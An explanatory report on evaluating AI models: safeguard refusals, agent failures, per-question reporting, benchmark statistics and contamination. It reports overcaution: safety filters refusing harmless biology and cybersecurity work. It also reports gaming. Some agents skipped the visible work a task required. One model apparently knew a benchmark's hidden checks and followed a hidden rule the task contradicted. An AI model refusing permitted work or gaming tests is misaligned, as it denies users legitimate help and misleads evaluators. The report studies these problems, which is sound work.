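On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier that cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in the company's own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September, with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic still diverts life-sciences research and several kinds of security work to its Opus models.

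Outside tests also show that the filters loosened, but many refusals remained. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how a program, game or other simulated environment would respond to an action. Of the 1,632 tasks, Fable 5 refused 1,309 and Fable 5.1 refused 668, while Opus 5 refused 1,044 and Opus 5.5 refused 675. None of the other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, refused any. *GLOBEBENCH* attributes nearly all the refusals to Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, which can block harmless work.

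Opus 5.5 scored 26.35% with refusals counted as failures, and succeeded on about 45% of the tasks it answered. GPT-6 Astra led with 49.57% on all the tasks. Comparing that with the 45% doesn't show which model is better, because the tasks that Opus 5.5 refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

Fable 5.1 still refused most professional biology tasks. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran its own benchmarks on the model the day it was released. The model answered seven of the 100 tasks in one drug-development set. It never refused tasks about zebrafish, mice and other model organisms, but often refused to interpret human genetic variants. Refusals were rare on the everyday puzzles of *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested the newer Fable 5.2.

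None of these tests repeats the MedQA questions, so they don't show how many of the 222 refusals would remain. Most have probably gone, since the August update targeted educational and medical questions of that kind.

Other companies also change their safeguards without changing a model's name, so a refusal rate should be reported with the date of the test. Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous biology prompts rise by almost 30%, while Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed.

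### Stopping early and taking shortcuts

Some failures come from how a model approaches a task. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) built *MYPCBENCH*, a simulated office computer with 17 web applications and 184 tasks, such as sending money to a friend or planning a party. They tested two models from each of three families: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. A language model checked each run against a list of requirements, 1,191 in all.

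Stopping too soon was the most common failure, accounting for 354 unmet requirements. The two GPT models had 235 of these, about three and a half times the two Claude models' 66. But judging by the average scores, the GPT models also missed nearly twice as many requirements overall, so early stopping made up about twice as large a share of their missed requirements as of the Claude models'.

The Claude models, by contrast, sometimes read an application's data through a programming console, or by sending commands straight to the application, and never did the visible work that the task required. In one run, Claude looked up information about three projects this way without opening any of them. The GPT models typed even more commands, so the difference was in what Claude used them for. Claude's shortcut would have been fine for a user who wanted only the information, so this failure is partly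 due to how the task was scored.

Jang and colleagues told the GPT and Qwen models, but not Claude, to use typed commands for looking things up and the visible applications for the work itself. In a preliminary run without this hint, GPT-5.5 scored about 24 points lower than it had with no command tool. A one-sentence hint cannot teach a model to operate an application, so much of that loss must have come from habit. The early stops in the main results happened despite the hint.

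Test software can produce failures. Adding the command tool cut the smaller Qwen model's average score from 20.2% to 7.0%, because the model kept mixing the two tools' formats, which produced commands that did not work. The limit of 100 turns per task could also affect families unequally. Opus 4.6 was still completing more tasks as it neared 100 steps, whereas the GPT models had levelled off by about 60.

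With two models per family and one run per task, these are good descriptions of six models and only suggestions about three families.

### Why the family name is not a cause

Model families can differ in their training data and methods, their filters, their default settings and the tools that a tester provides, and a comparison of families varies all of these at once. Testing more models or questions makes the gap more certain, but it does not separate the possible causes, because they still vary together from one family to another.

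A cause of failure can also appear or disappear while the name stays the same. Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 are both Claude models, but filters blocked only one of them on the logic puzzles. In August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier without renaming the model. To identify a cause, an evaluator has to change one factor and keep the others fixed.

### An order of diagnosis

The order below puts cheap checks before expensive ones, and each step removes failures that would confuse the next.

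1. Read the full responses, along with any error message, the reported model name and the recorded reason for stopping. For tasks with several steps, find out where the run ended. LatchBio found that most blocks on its biosecurity tasks came almost at once, while on its other benchmarks most came after the model had begun its analysis, often after it had opened a data file. The wording of the request would not explain those.

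2. Separate refusals from errors, and set aside lost connections and unreadable output. Then recalculate the gap between families on the questions that every model answered. Most of Fable 5's apparent weakness on MedQA disappears at this step.

3. Rerun the remaining failures several times and record the dates. Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question once, so some of their 36 wrong answers may be chance misses.

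4. Change the wording, the scoring and the test software, one at a time. If an instruction to check every requirement cures the failure, a habit is the likely cause; if a different grader cures it, the fault is in the scoring. Software can change refusals too. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3% in another program called Pi. If a failure survives all these changes, missing knowledge or skill becomes the best explanation, and supplying the relevant fact can help to tell which.

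5. Compare generations of the family. A failure that begins with one release points to something that changed in it. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Weidener and colleagues found 23 requests that the newer model usually refused and the older one usually answered, and none the other way round. An even cleaner comparison uses one model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable 5.1 and, with looser filters for approved users, as Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. Apart from chance variation, the safeguards should account for that gap.

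6. Where a developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, compare the base model with its tuned versions. If the base model and all its descendants fail, the cause probably lies in the first round of training. If only one tuned version fails, its later training is the better suspect. Base models are poor at following instructions, so the test should give them worked examples or compare the probabilities of the answers; otherwise a problem with format can look like missing knowledge. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this comparison for Claude, which means that outside evaluators can rule out many causes of a Claude failure but can rarely trace it to a stage of training.

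## Reporting results by family and by question

What evaluators publish determines whether outsiders can find a failure specific to one model family, or rule out a cause for it. An overall score hides the failure, and a file that marks each answer right or wrong is of little use without an account of how the evaluator produced it. A useful report includes the overall score, the result for each question and that account, and it states how certain each figure is.

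### What a useful report contains

The invented results below compare three models from family Z with 12 models of similar ability from four other families. Each model answered each of the benchmark's 1,000 questions five times. The evaluator searched half the questions for patterns and kept the other half as a holdout.

| Question group | Questions | Family Z (3 models) | Other families (12 models) | Gap in points (95% interval) | Refused, Z / others | Status |
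|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 83.0% | 89.6% | −6.6 (−8.8 to −4.4) | 1.9% / 0.9% | Overall score |
| Three or more lookups, search half | 40 | 10% | 90% | −80 | 0% / 0% | Suggested a cluster |
| Three or more lookups, holdout half | 40 | 15% | 85% | −70 (−81 to −59) | 0% / 0% | Confirmed |
| Double negatives, search half | 20 | 60% | 85% | −25 | 5% / 0% | Suggested a cluster |
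| Double negatives, holdout half | 20 | 80% | 85% | −5 (−22 to +12) | 0% / 0% | Not confirmed |
| Everything else | 880 | 90% | 90% | 0 (−2 to +2) | 2.0% / 1.0% | |

The search rows have no intervals because the evaluator picked those groups for their large gaps, and an ordinary interval would make the gaps look more certain than they are. On the holdout, the lookup gap barely shrank, while the gap on double negatives fell from 25 points to 5. The report should still include the double negatives, because readers need to know how many ideas the evaluator tried. Their "not confirmed" result also doesn't rule out a weakness, because with only 20 questions the interval still includes a gap of 22 points.

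The counts of models matter as much as the counts of questions, because these intervals cover only the choice of questions and don't indicate whether the next Z model will have the same trouble. The refusal column rules out refusals as an explanation for the lookup failures. It also lets readers judge any accuracy figure the report gives for answered questions only.

Notes under the table should list every description the evaluator searched, the rule for confirming a cluster, how the evaluator grouped models into families, and the date, prompt, software and settings of the test. Settings can change a score by more than the gap between families. Epoch AI ran an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings, but could not trace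 it further because testers often don't publish their prompts.

### Whether there are enough questions to separate two models

Suppose two models answer the same $N$ questions, and only model A is right on $b$ of them and only model B on $c$. The questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap between them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how many questions a benchmark would need for a test at the 5% level to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time:

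$$N^*=\frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},\qquad \delta=\frac{b-c}{N},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{b+c}{N}-\delta^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap in accuracy and $\sigma^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' results. Kotawala calls $N/N^*$ the resolution ratio. If it is below 1, the benchmark is too small to reliably distinguish two models whose accuracies differ by $\delta$.

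Of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, Gemma 7B alone answered 295 correctly and Llama 3 8B alone answered 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The formula gives about 20,300 questions, so the ratio is only about 0.5. The gap is still significant under one standard test (p = 0.049), but not under a more exact version of that test (p = 0.054).

The number of questions needed to separate two models depends on how often they disagree, which their average scores don't show. Among the ten leading models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard that Kotawala used, the second and third were 1.73 points apart, and the fifth and sixth were 1.88 apart. The second and third disagreed on 360 questions, and separating them would take 778 questions. The fifth and sixth disagreed on 3,134 and would need 5,787. An outsider can count these disagreements only from results for each question.

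Four of the nine neighbouring pairs in that top ten were unresolved even with 12,032 questions. In a separate set of 40 comparisons between small models, all seven gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, as were four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All the larger gaps were resolved. The models in an unresolved pair may still differ, but their printed order is weak evidence of which is better, and many such near ties reverse when the mix of questions changes.

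Kotawala's adjustment for subjects is especially relevant to clusters. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 433 questions would be enough to resolve that gap if every question were independent. But the gap came largely from a few subjects, so a benchmark with other subjects might have shown a different one. Adjusting for this raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, which is more than MMLU-Pro has. It also raises the number of unresolved pairs of models from four to six. The adjustment is rough because there are only 14 subjects. When Kotawala resampled them, the fourth and fifth models came out unresolved just 55% of the time.

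The same formula shows which cells of a detailed table can support a conclusion. Cells with few questions can reveal only large weaknesses. If two models disagree on 30% of the questions, the smallest gap that a test would reliably detect is about 5 points with 1,000 questions, 22 points with 40 and 29 points with 20.

### The case for publishing every result

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made the best-known case for detailed reporting in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023). They recommend breaking results down by any feature of the questions that might affect performance, and designing benchmarks so that those features vary systematically. They also want researchers to publish each system's result on each question, along with the question's labels.

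One of their examples closely resembles a family-specific failure. An AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed some cancers that all six had found. The developers could not easily explain those misses. A hospital that knew only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists with the system, but the breakdown suggested using both.

Their other main argument is that without the original results, anyone who wants to check a claim or ask a new question has to run the whole evaluation again, which is expensive for large models. Yet only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, according to a 2018 analysis they cite. Cleaning and documenting data brings researchers little credit, and some fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first.

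*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the paper behind the OpenEval repository, gives an example of what outsiders can find in such data. One bAbI task is meant to test simple deduction with questions such as what Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another. As with the Navigation questions, the groups corresponded to the correct answer. Some models apparently preferred certain animals, so their scores partly measured that preference instead of deduction.

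### What is public now

The largest collection is AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* at Stanford, with 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million questions from 270 benchmarks. It lists 781 AI subjects, meaning models or agents, and holds less than 2% of the more than 6.5 billion responses it would have if every subject had answered every question. Coverage is very uneven. A test of factual recall has 170 subjects, while one set of over 1.1 million reasoning questions has answers from a single Llama model and no grades. Comparing families requires answers to the same questions from several models by each of several developers, and many entries don't have them. The entry for AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* identifies its 26 subjects only by codes, so nobody could sort them into families.

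Much of the research on shared errors and family differences relies on two older sources, Stanford's HELM project and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. HELM published results for each question early on, and Burnell and colleagues cited it as an example to follow. AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* packages HELM results for 180 models and 21,905 questions under an open licence and names each model's developer. Hugging Face's records for the leaderboard cover thousands of downloadable models, but not Claude, GPT or Gemini. OpenEval converts records from HELM and other sources into one format and has 10.7 million responses from 444 models. It can also store the exact prompt, the settings and the model's full answer, which an evaluator needs to tell a refusal from a mistake.

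Epoch AI publishes logs of the full exchanges and scoring for most benchmarks that it runs itself. Readers can use them to find the cause of a surprising score. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because answers in the wrong format get no marks. Visitors must pass a CAPTCHA, which is meant to keep out programs that collect text for training. The logs leave out MATH Level 5 because of copyright and include only ten public questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

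Some publications report results by question but not by model family. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gives a score for each of its 236 questions, but every score is an average over 17 models. Readers can therefore see which questions are hard but not which developer's models fail them.

### What developers disclose

Developers' own reports usually give detailed results by benchmark but few by question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports separate results for dozens of tests, from programming to organic chemistry, and notes which of the two versions each test used. It also separates abstentions from errors on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.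 The card's table of contents lists no results by question, and most of its figures for other companies' models come from those companies' publications or public leaderboards. Readers therefore can't count the questions that only one of two competing models answered correctly, or be sure that both models were tested under the same conditions.

Developers publish some finer breakdowns. According to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for the earlier Fable 5 lists separate FrontierCode scores for a harder subset (29.3%) and the broader set (46.3%), averaged over five attempts at each task.

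The cards also include corrections. Anthropic amended the Fable 5 card because it described a grading change on one benchmark that did not yet apply to the published scores. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some alignment tests, with results on the new versions in an appendix. These notes are useful because two scores under the same test name may not be comparable. But outsiders could hardly have caught the grading error without the individual results.

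Melanie Mitchell, one of Burnell's co-authors, acknowledges in the Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research* that new publishing habits aren't enough on their own when so much development happens in industry. She suggests that regulators might eventually require certain tests, as they do for medical products.

### Objections to detailed reporting

Publishing questions can ruin a benchmark. Developers gather training data from the public web, so a later model may answer a question correctly because it saw that question in training, and nobody can withdraw a question once it has spread. Publishing full logs is riskier, because they can contain worked solutions by strong models. A public list of the questions each family fails would also give that family's developer a convenient set to train on.

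This objection is a strong reason not to release every question but a weak one for withholding results, because an evaluator can avoid much of the problem by publishing the response matrix with coded question numbers and descriptors but no text. Readers can then compare two models or recount a cluster, but they would need the text to find a wrong answer key. To protect the questions, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes holdouts, access for verified users or delayed release, and argues that developers can more easily filter out questions they know about. These measures help only partly, since filtering depends on the developer's goodwill, a delay protects a benchmark only for a while, and a CAPTCHA doesn't stop a person from copying. Even private questions reach the company whose model answers them, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC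 Prize therefore would not run its private test on Fable 5 under Anthropic's data-retention rule.

Detailed tables also make cherry-picking easier. Five families and 20 question groups make 100 cells, and a few will look significant by chance. A developer could advertise its best cell while a rival advertised the developer's worst, and both figures would be accurate.

Burnell and colleagues recommend large and varied sets of questions, corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing the features in advance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) is a good example of how to report small cells. In one comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another, a gain of 15 points that could be due to chance. The researchers report that four problems changed for the better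 and one for the worse, that the interval runs from −7 to +37 points, and that the p-value is 1 after correction for 40 tests. They also mark which comparisons they had planned, though readers have to trust such a plan unless it was published before the test. No format can stop an advertiser from quoting one cell, but leaving the cells out wouldn't stop selective reporting either, because a developer can choose which benchmarks to mention.

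Buyers have to pick a model and can't study 100 cells for each candidate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model a score of 65, the highest of 74 models, on an index where the median is 40. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a score that far above the median is informative, and a buyer could reasonably decide on that score alone.

But few buyers choose on that number alone. The same page lists Fable 5.2 as the most expensive of 73 models, at $26.54 per index task. Buyers also can't tell from a high score whether the model fails on work that matters to them. Burnell makes this point in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* about a chatbot that scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The developer's report gave no details of which questions the chatbot had failed.

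A report can keep the headline score and let buyers reweight the question groups to match their own work. If 30% of a company's work needed three or more lookups and the rest resembled "everything else" in the invented table, family Z would trail by 21 points instead of 6.6, based on the holdout results. Reweighting works only if buyers know roughly what their work consists of and each group has enough questions to give a stable estimate. For a buyer whose work is varied and hard to predict, the overall score may still be the best guide.

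## Correcting a family's failures without overfitting to the benchmark

A developer can use published results for each question to find its models' weaknesses and try to fix them. Fixing failures caused by filters requires no new training data. If the models lack a skill, more training might help, but acting on the results also changes what the benchmark measures.

Suppose a field has 100 kinds of question and a model is weak at ten of them. A benchmark covers 20 of the kinds, including two of the weak ones, so its results correctly suggest that the model is weak at one kind in ten. After the developer fixes those two, the benchmark shows no weaknesses, although the model is still weak at eight of the 100 kinds. The benchmark no longer represents the field because the developer used it to choose what to fix, even though the repair was real and nobody trained on the benchmark's questions.

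Overfitting to the benchmark is worse, because the model improves on the benchmark's particular questions without improving as much on new questions of the same kind. In the example, the model might still be weak at all ten.

A model misses some questions in a single run only by chance. It will get many of those right the next time without any training, so comparing its scores on the missed questions before and after a repair would wrongly credit the repair with that gain.

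### How little 40 questions can settle

At 90% accuracy, a score on 40 questions has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. A model that gets 36 of them right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 77% to 96%. With 400 questions, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several versions of a model, that score tends to exaggerate the version's true accuracy. If ten versions all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average. Versions of one model usually fail many of the same questions, so the real exaggeration would be smaller.

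If the developer fixes all the versions before seeing any scores, it is easy to allow for this. For $k$ versions and $n$ questions drawn at random, a standard bound is

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

To be 95% sure that all ten versions' scores are within five points of their true values, the developer needs about 1,200 questions. For 1,000 versions, the developer needs only about 2,100, because the required number of questions grows with the logarithm of $k$, the number of versions.

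### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The bound fails if the developer looks at one score before deciding what to try next, because the later versions then depend on the test questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack on a public leaderboard to show how much damage this can do. The attacker knows nothing about the subject, and the questions have yes/no answers.

1. The attacker submits many random answer sheets and sees the score of each one.
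2. The attacker keeps the sheets that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, the attacker submits the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

On 4,000 questions, the best of 1,000 random answer sheets would typically score 52.6%. About 500 of the sheets score above half, and each of those is slightly more likely than not to be right on any given question. A majority vote among them adds up these small advantages and scores about 61%, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

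In the worst case, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ when choices depend on earlier scores, and to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ when they do not. In the first case, a hundred times as many attempts can make the error ten times as large. No developer would submit random answers, but trying many small changes, keeping each one that raises the score and combining them is similar.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates a more innocent version of the problem. Its 20,000 records each had 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than half the time. An analyst used half the records for training and the other half as a holdout. They chose 500 features that correlated with the label in both halves, combined them, and measured an accuracy of over 63% on the same holdout. Because the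 analyst had already used the holdout to check each feature, a seemingly prudent step, it was useless for judging the combination.

For the same reason, the holdout questions that confirmed a cluster, as in JANUS, can't also provide an independent test of its repair.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both papers propose ways to keep test questions useful for longer by revealing less about them. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the holdout. For each new version, the program compares its score on the training questions with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score plus random noise. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops answering altogether.

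In the simulation, the method prevented the false 63% result with a threshold of four percentage points. In theory, the number of checks it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of checks that reveal overfitting grows no faster than roughly the square of that size.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the version they recommend for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two scores. If a new model version and the previous best disagree on ten of 40 questions, the Ladder would report a net gain of four questions but not a net gain of two. Under the Ladder, the worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of $\log k/n$, so extra attempts add little error. A follow-up, *Toward a Better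 Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), found that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts that submit. A company where several teams each track their own best score would face the same problem.

These are worst cases, and real competitions can show much less overfitting. Blum and Hardt reran the Ladder on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict the quality of photos. The ordinary leaderboard had overfitted very little, and the two methods gave nearly the same rankings. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

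A 40-question cluster is too small for either method, since evaluating with reasonable precision even ten versions fixed in advance would take more than a thousand questions. But a developer who can describe the cluster can write more questions.

### Public questions against fresh equivalents

Researchers measure overfitting directly by comparing a model's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on new questions of the same kind. An early example is GSM1k (2024), a newly written set of school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. Later studies have applied this comparison to stronger models and harder questions.

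*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the writing of fresh problems. A language model turns each public problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills in valid values, and a program that calculates the answer. The programs must reproduce the original answer before anyone uses them. The researchers then tested 16 models from nine families on the original problems and the fresh ones.

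Average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, and every model did worse. The drop was about half as large on the 2025 problems, which had circulated for less time. Accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, which is widely known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but much less widely used. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models had become familiar with specific AIME problems.

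That is the most likely explanation, because rewriting alone didn't lower scores on the other two benchmarks. Experts also checked the new AIME problems and accepted all of them. But each year has only 30 original problems, and competition problems often depend on carefully chosen numbers. In some failures, a model used a feature of the original solution that no longer applied. That could happen because the model had memorized the original, or because the new numbers had removed a convenient shortcut.

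Scores on programming tasks drop by similar amounts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a test called MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. This is weaker evidence than the AIME result because the test had no comparable set of unfamiliar tasks to show whether the changes themselves made the work harder. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two small models also lost accuracy on much simpler school science questions when a program rephrased them.

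Some models were plainly trained on the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four public base models a few solved examples and one question, then let them continue generating text after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then reproduced other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including one with a typing error from the original, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

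When every recited question counted as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four. The recitation is strong evidence that ERNIE had memorised those questions, but the lower average is not an estimate of its ability, since a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised.

A developer that builds on a public base model may start with a model that was trained on leaked benchmark questions, even if the developer never trains on the benchmark itself. A model family can also appear to lack a skill if rival families have memorised the benchmark's answers and it hasn't. The developer should therefore run rival models, as well as its own, on the new questions before attempting a repair.

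### What targeted training has achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree's descriptions of a model's weak areas could guide training. They searched for weaknesses using 4,000 questions from MATH and 600 from DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, and kept another 1,000 MATH questions and 400 DS-1000 questions for testing. They found nine weak areas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH and five in DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on DS-1000.

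GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 new questions with answers for each benchmark. Each question targeted a weak area picked at random. Zeng and colleagues trained each model on its set of questions and answers, using five random seeds.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 48.70% | 52.42% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B | DS-1000 | 29.20% | 36.90% | 7.7 |

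The EvalTree paper compared training on EvalTree's questions with training on the same amount of data produced in several other ways. Questions guided only by a general description of the benchmark raised the MATH score by about 1.5 points, two-fifths of the gain from EvalTree's questions. EvalTree's questions also worked better than questions based on weaknesses listed by two other methods. TextDiff uses a language model to compare 50 failed questions with 50 successful ones, and QualEval sorts the questions into a flat list of 20 skills and picks those with the lowest scores. EvalTree's questions even worked slightly better than questions taken directly from the benchmark's search set.

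These gains are large for 128 questions, but they don't show that the descriptions alone were responsible. The prompt for each new question also included five benchmark questions as examples, and with EvalTree those examples came from the weak area. The prompt included an instruction not to copy them, but they may have helped as much as the description. The test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would do better on other material. The method of building the tree also made a large difference for programming. An alternative tree gave a similar result on MATH, but a gain of only 4.2 points on DS-1000.

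Accuracy on a whole test set can also hide losses in particular groups. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) looked for such losses in an image model that distinguishes five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They chose one group that the model often got wrong, sitting white teddy bears, and trained the model on 20 more such images.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
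| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error groups sharing the colour or the pose | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error groups sharing neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The repair raised accuracy on related groups but lowered it on the others. If the repaired group made up 1% of all images and the related groups 30%, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues think the model overfitted to the new images. It may simply have become more likely to answer "teddy bear", since every new image showed one.

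Repairing many groups together worked better. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues added 500 images, starting with the groups that had the lowest accuracy, and overall accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%. That is more than half the gain from the targeted images, which is a good reason to include a random control in any repair.

In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for language models. Their program searches for questions that a model gets wrong, and they trained two models on the failures it found. Accuracy on error-prone questions rose until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples. Beyond that, the gains shrank and accuracy sometimes fell slightly, perhaps because many examples were alike. Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. A targeted repair may therefore need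 only a few hundred varied questions.

### A repair worked through

Suppose the developer of the invented family X wants to correct its models' failures on the cluster of 40 three-lookup questions, and has ruled out filters, formatting and faulty answer keys as causes. It could then proceed as follows.

1. Describe the weakness in words, such as "The answer requires three lookups, each using the result of the one before". This says nothing about the benchmark's subjects, layout or phrasing.

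2. Write new questions from the description. The writers should not have seen the benchmark's questions, and a program can calculate the answers. The developer needs perhaps 300 questions for training, 300 for comparing versions along the way, and 800 for a final test. Half of the final questions should use tables, and half should put the same kind of lookup into emails or meeting notes. Questions from one template must all go into the same set.

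3. Train without the benchmark's questions. The developer searches the training data for copies of them and checks whether the model can already recite any. It mixes the 300 new questions with ordinary training data to limit losses elsewhere, and trains a second copy of the model with 300 general questions instead.

4. Test on unseen equivalents. The developer can use the comparison questions as often as it likes, but it should choose one version before opening the final test. Rival models take the final test too.

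5. Check the untouched groups for losses. This needs many questions, because a small loss over a large area can outweigh a big gain in a small one.

6. Rerun the benchmark once.

The results might look like this.

| Test | Questions | X before | X after targeted training | X after general training | Similar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups in tables | 400 | 11% | 84% | 15% | 89% |
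| Three lookups in emails and notes | 400 | 13% | 78% | 16% | 87% |
| One or two lookups | 400 | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Other kinds of question | 4,000 | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| The benchmark's own cluster | 40 | 10% | 85% | Not run | 90% |

General training barely helped, so the gain came from the targeted questions and not simply from more training. Most of the gain carried over to emails and notes, which the targeted training did not include.

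The score on the other questions fell by 0.7 points. If the old and new versions disagree on 5% of those questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.35 points, so the loss is probably real. On the benchmark, the new version would lose about seven of those questions and gain 30 in the cluster. But for a user who asks only one three-lookup question in 100, the gain and the loss would almost cancel out. The developer could reduce the loss by adding more ordinary data and training again, but it would then need a new final test.

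The benchmark's cluster comes last because it adds the least information. The score of 34 out of 40 (85%) is close to the 84% on new table questions. A perfect score would have been suspicious, since a model with an 84% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 40 right only about once in 1,000 attempts. The most likely explanation would be that the training data included some of the benchmark's questions.

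### Whether a description is enough to train to the test

One could object that step 1 already reveals too much about the benchmark. With an accurate description, a developer can generate thousands of similar questions and raise its model's score without seeing the real ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this benchmaxxing and treats it as a separate problem from leaked questions. A developer can do it by imitating the questions, tuning the model to the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards.

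The objection is right that hiding the questions doesn't prevent overfitting. But training on a kind of question is also how a model learns a skill, so we can't tell from the training method whether the model has learned the skill or overfit. Suppose all 300 training questions use three linked tables and the answer is always in the last one. The model could learn to follow three links and copy the answer without learning to work out which lookups a question needs. It would then do well on the benchmark and on every new question in the same format.

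| Test after the repair | Memorised the questions | Learned the format | Learned the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own questions | High | High | High |
| New questions in the same format | Low | High | High |
| The same skill in an unfamiliar format | Low | Low | High |
| The same format, but with only one lookup needed | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |

To check whether X learned the skill or only the format, the developer can test it on three-lookup questions in a form that the training data never used. If X had scored 84% on tables but stayed near 13% on emails and notes, it would have learned only the format. Its 78% on emails and notes in the worked example is evidence that it learned the skill. However, the six-point gap between the two scores is larger than the two-point gap for similar models, so X may depend on the format a little.

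In the bottom row, by contrast, the question shows three linked tables, but the answer is in the first. A model that has learned to follow every link will now fail a question it used to get right.

A similar real case involves Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line and grades answers with hidden checks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges, but when testers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden checks use. Similar signs appeared in 14.3% of 63 tasks during ordinary work, compared with 1.6% for the earlier Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites an audit in which testers changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule. A model might guess some hidden rules from general knowledge, but that doesn't easily explain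 why it would follow one that the task contradicts.

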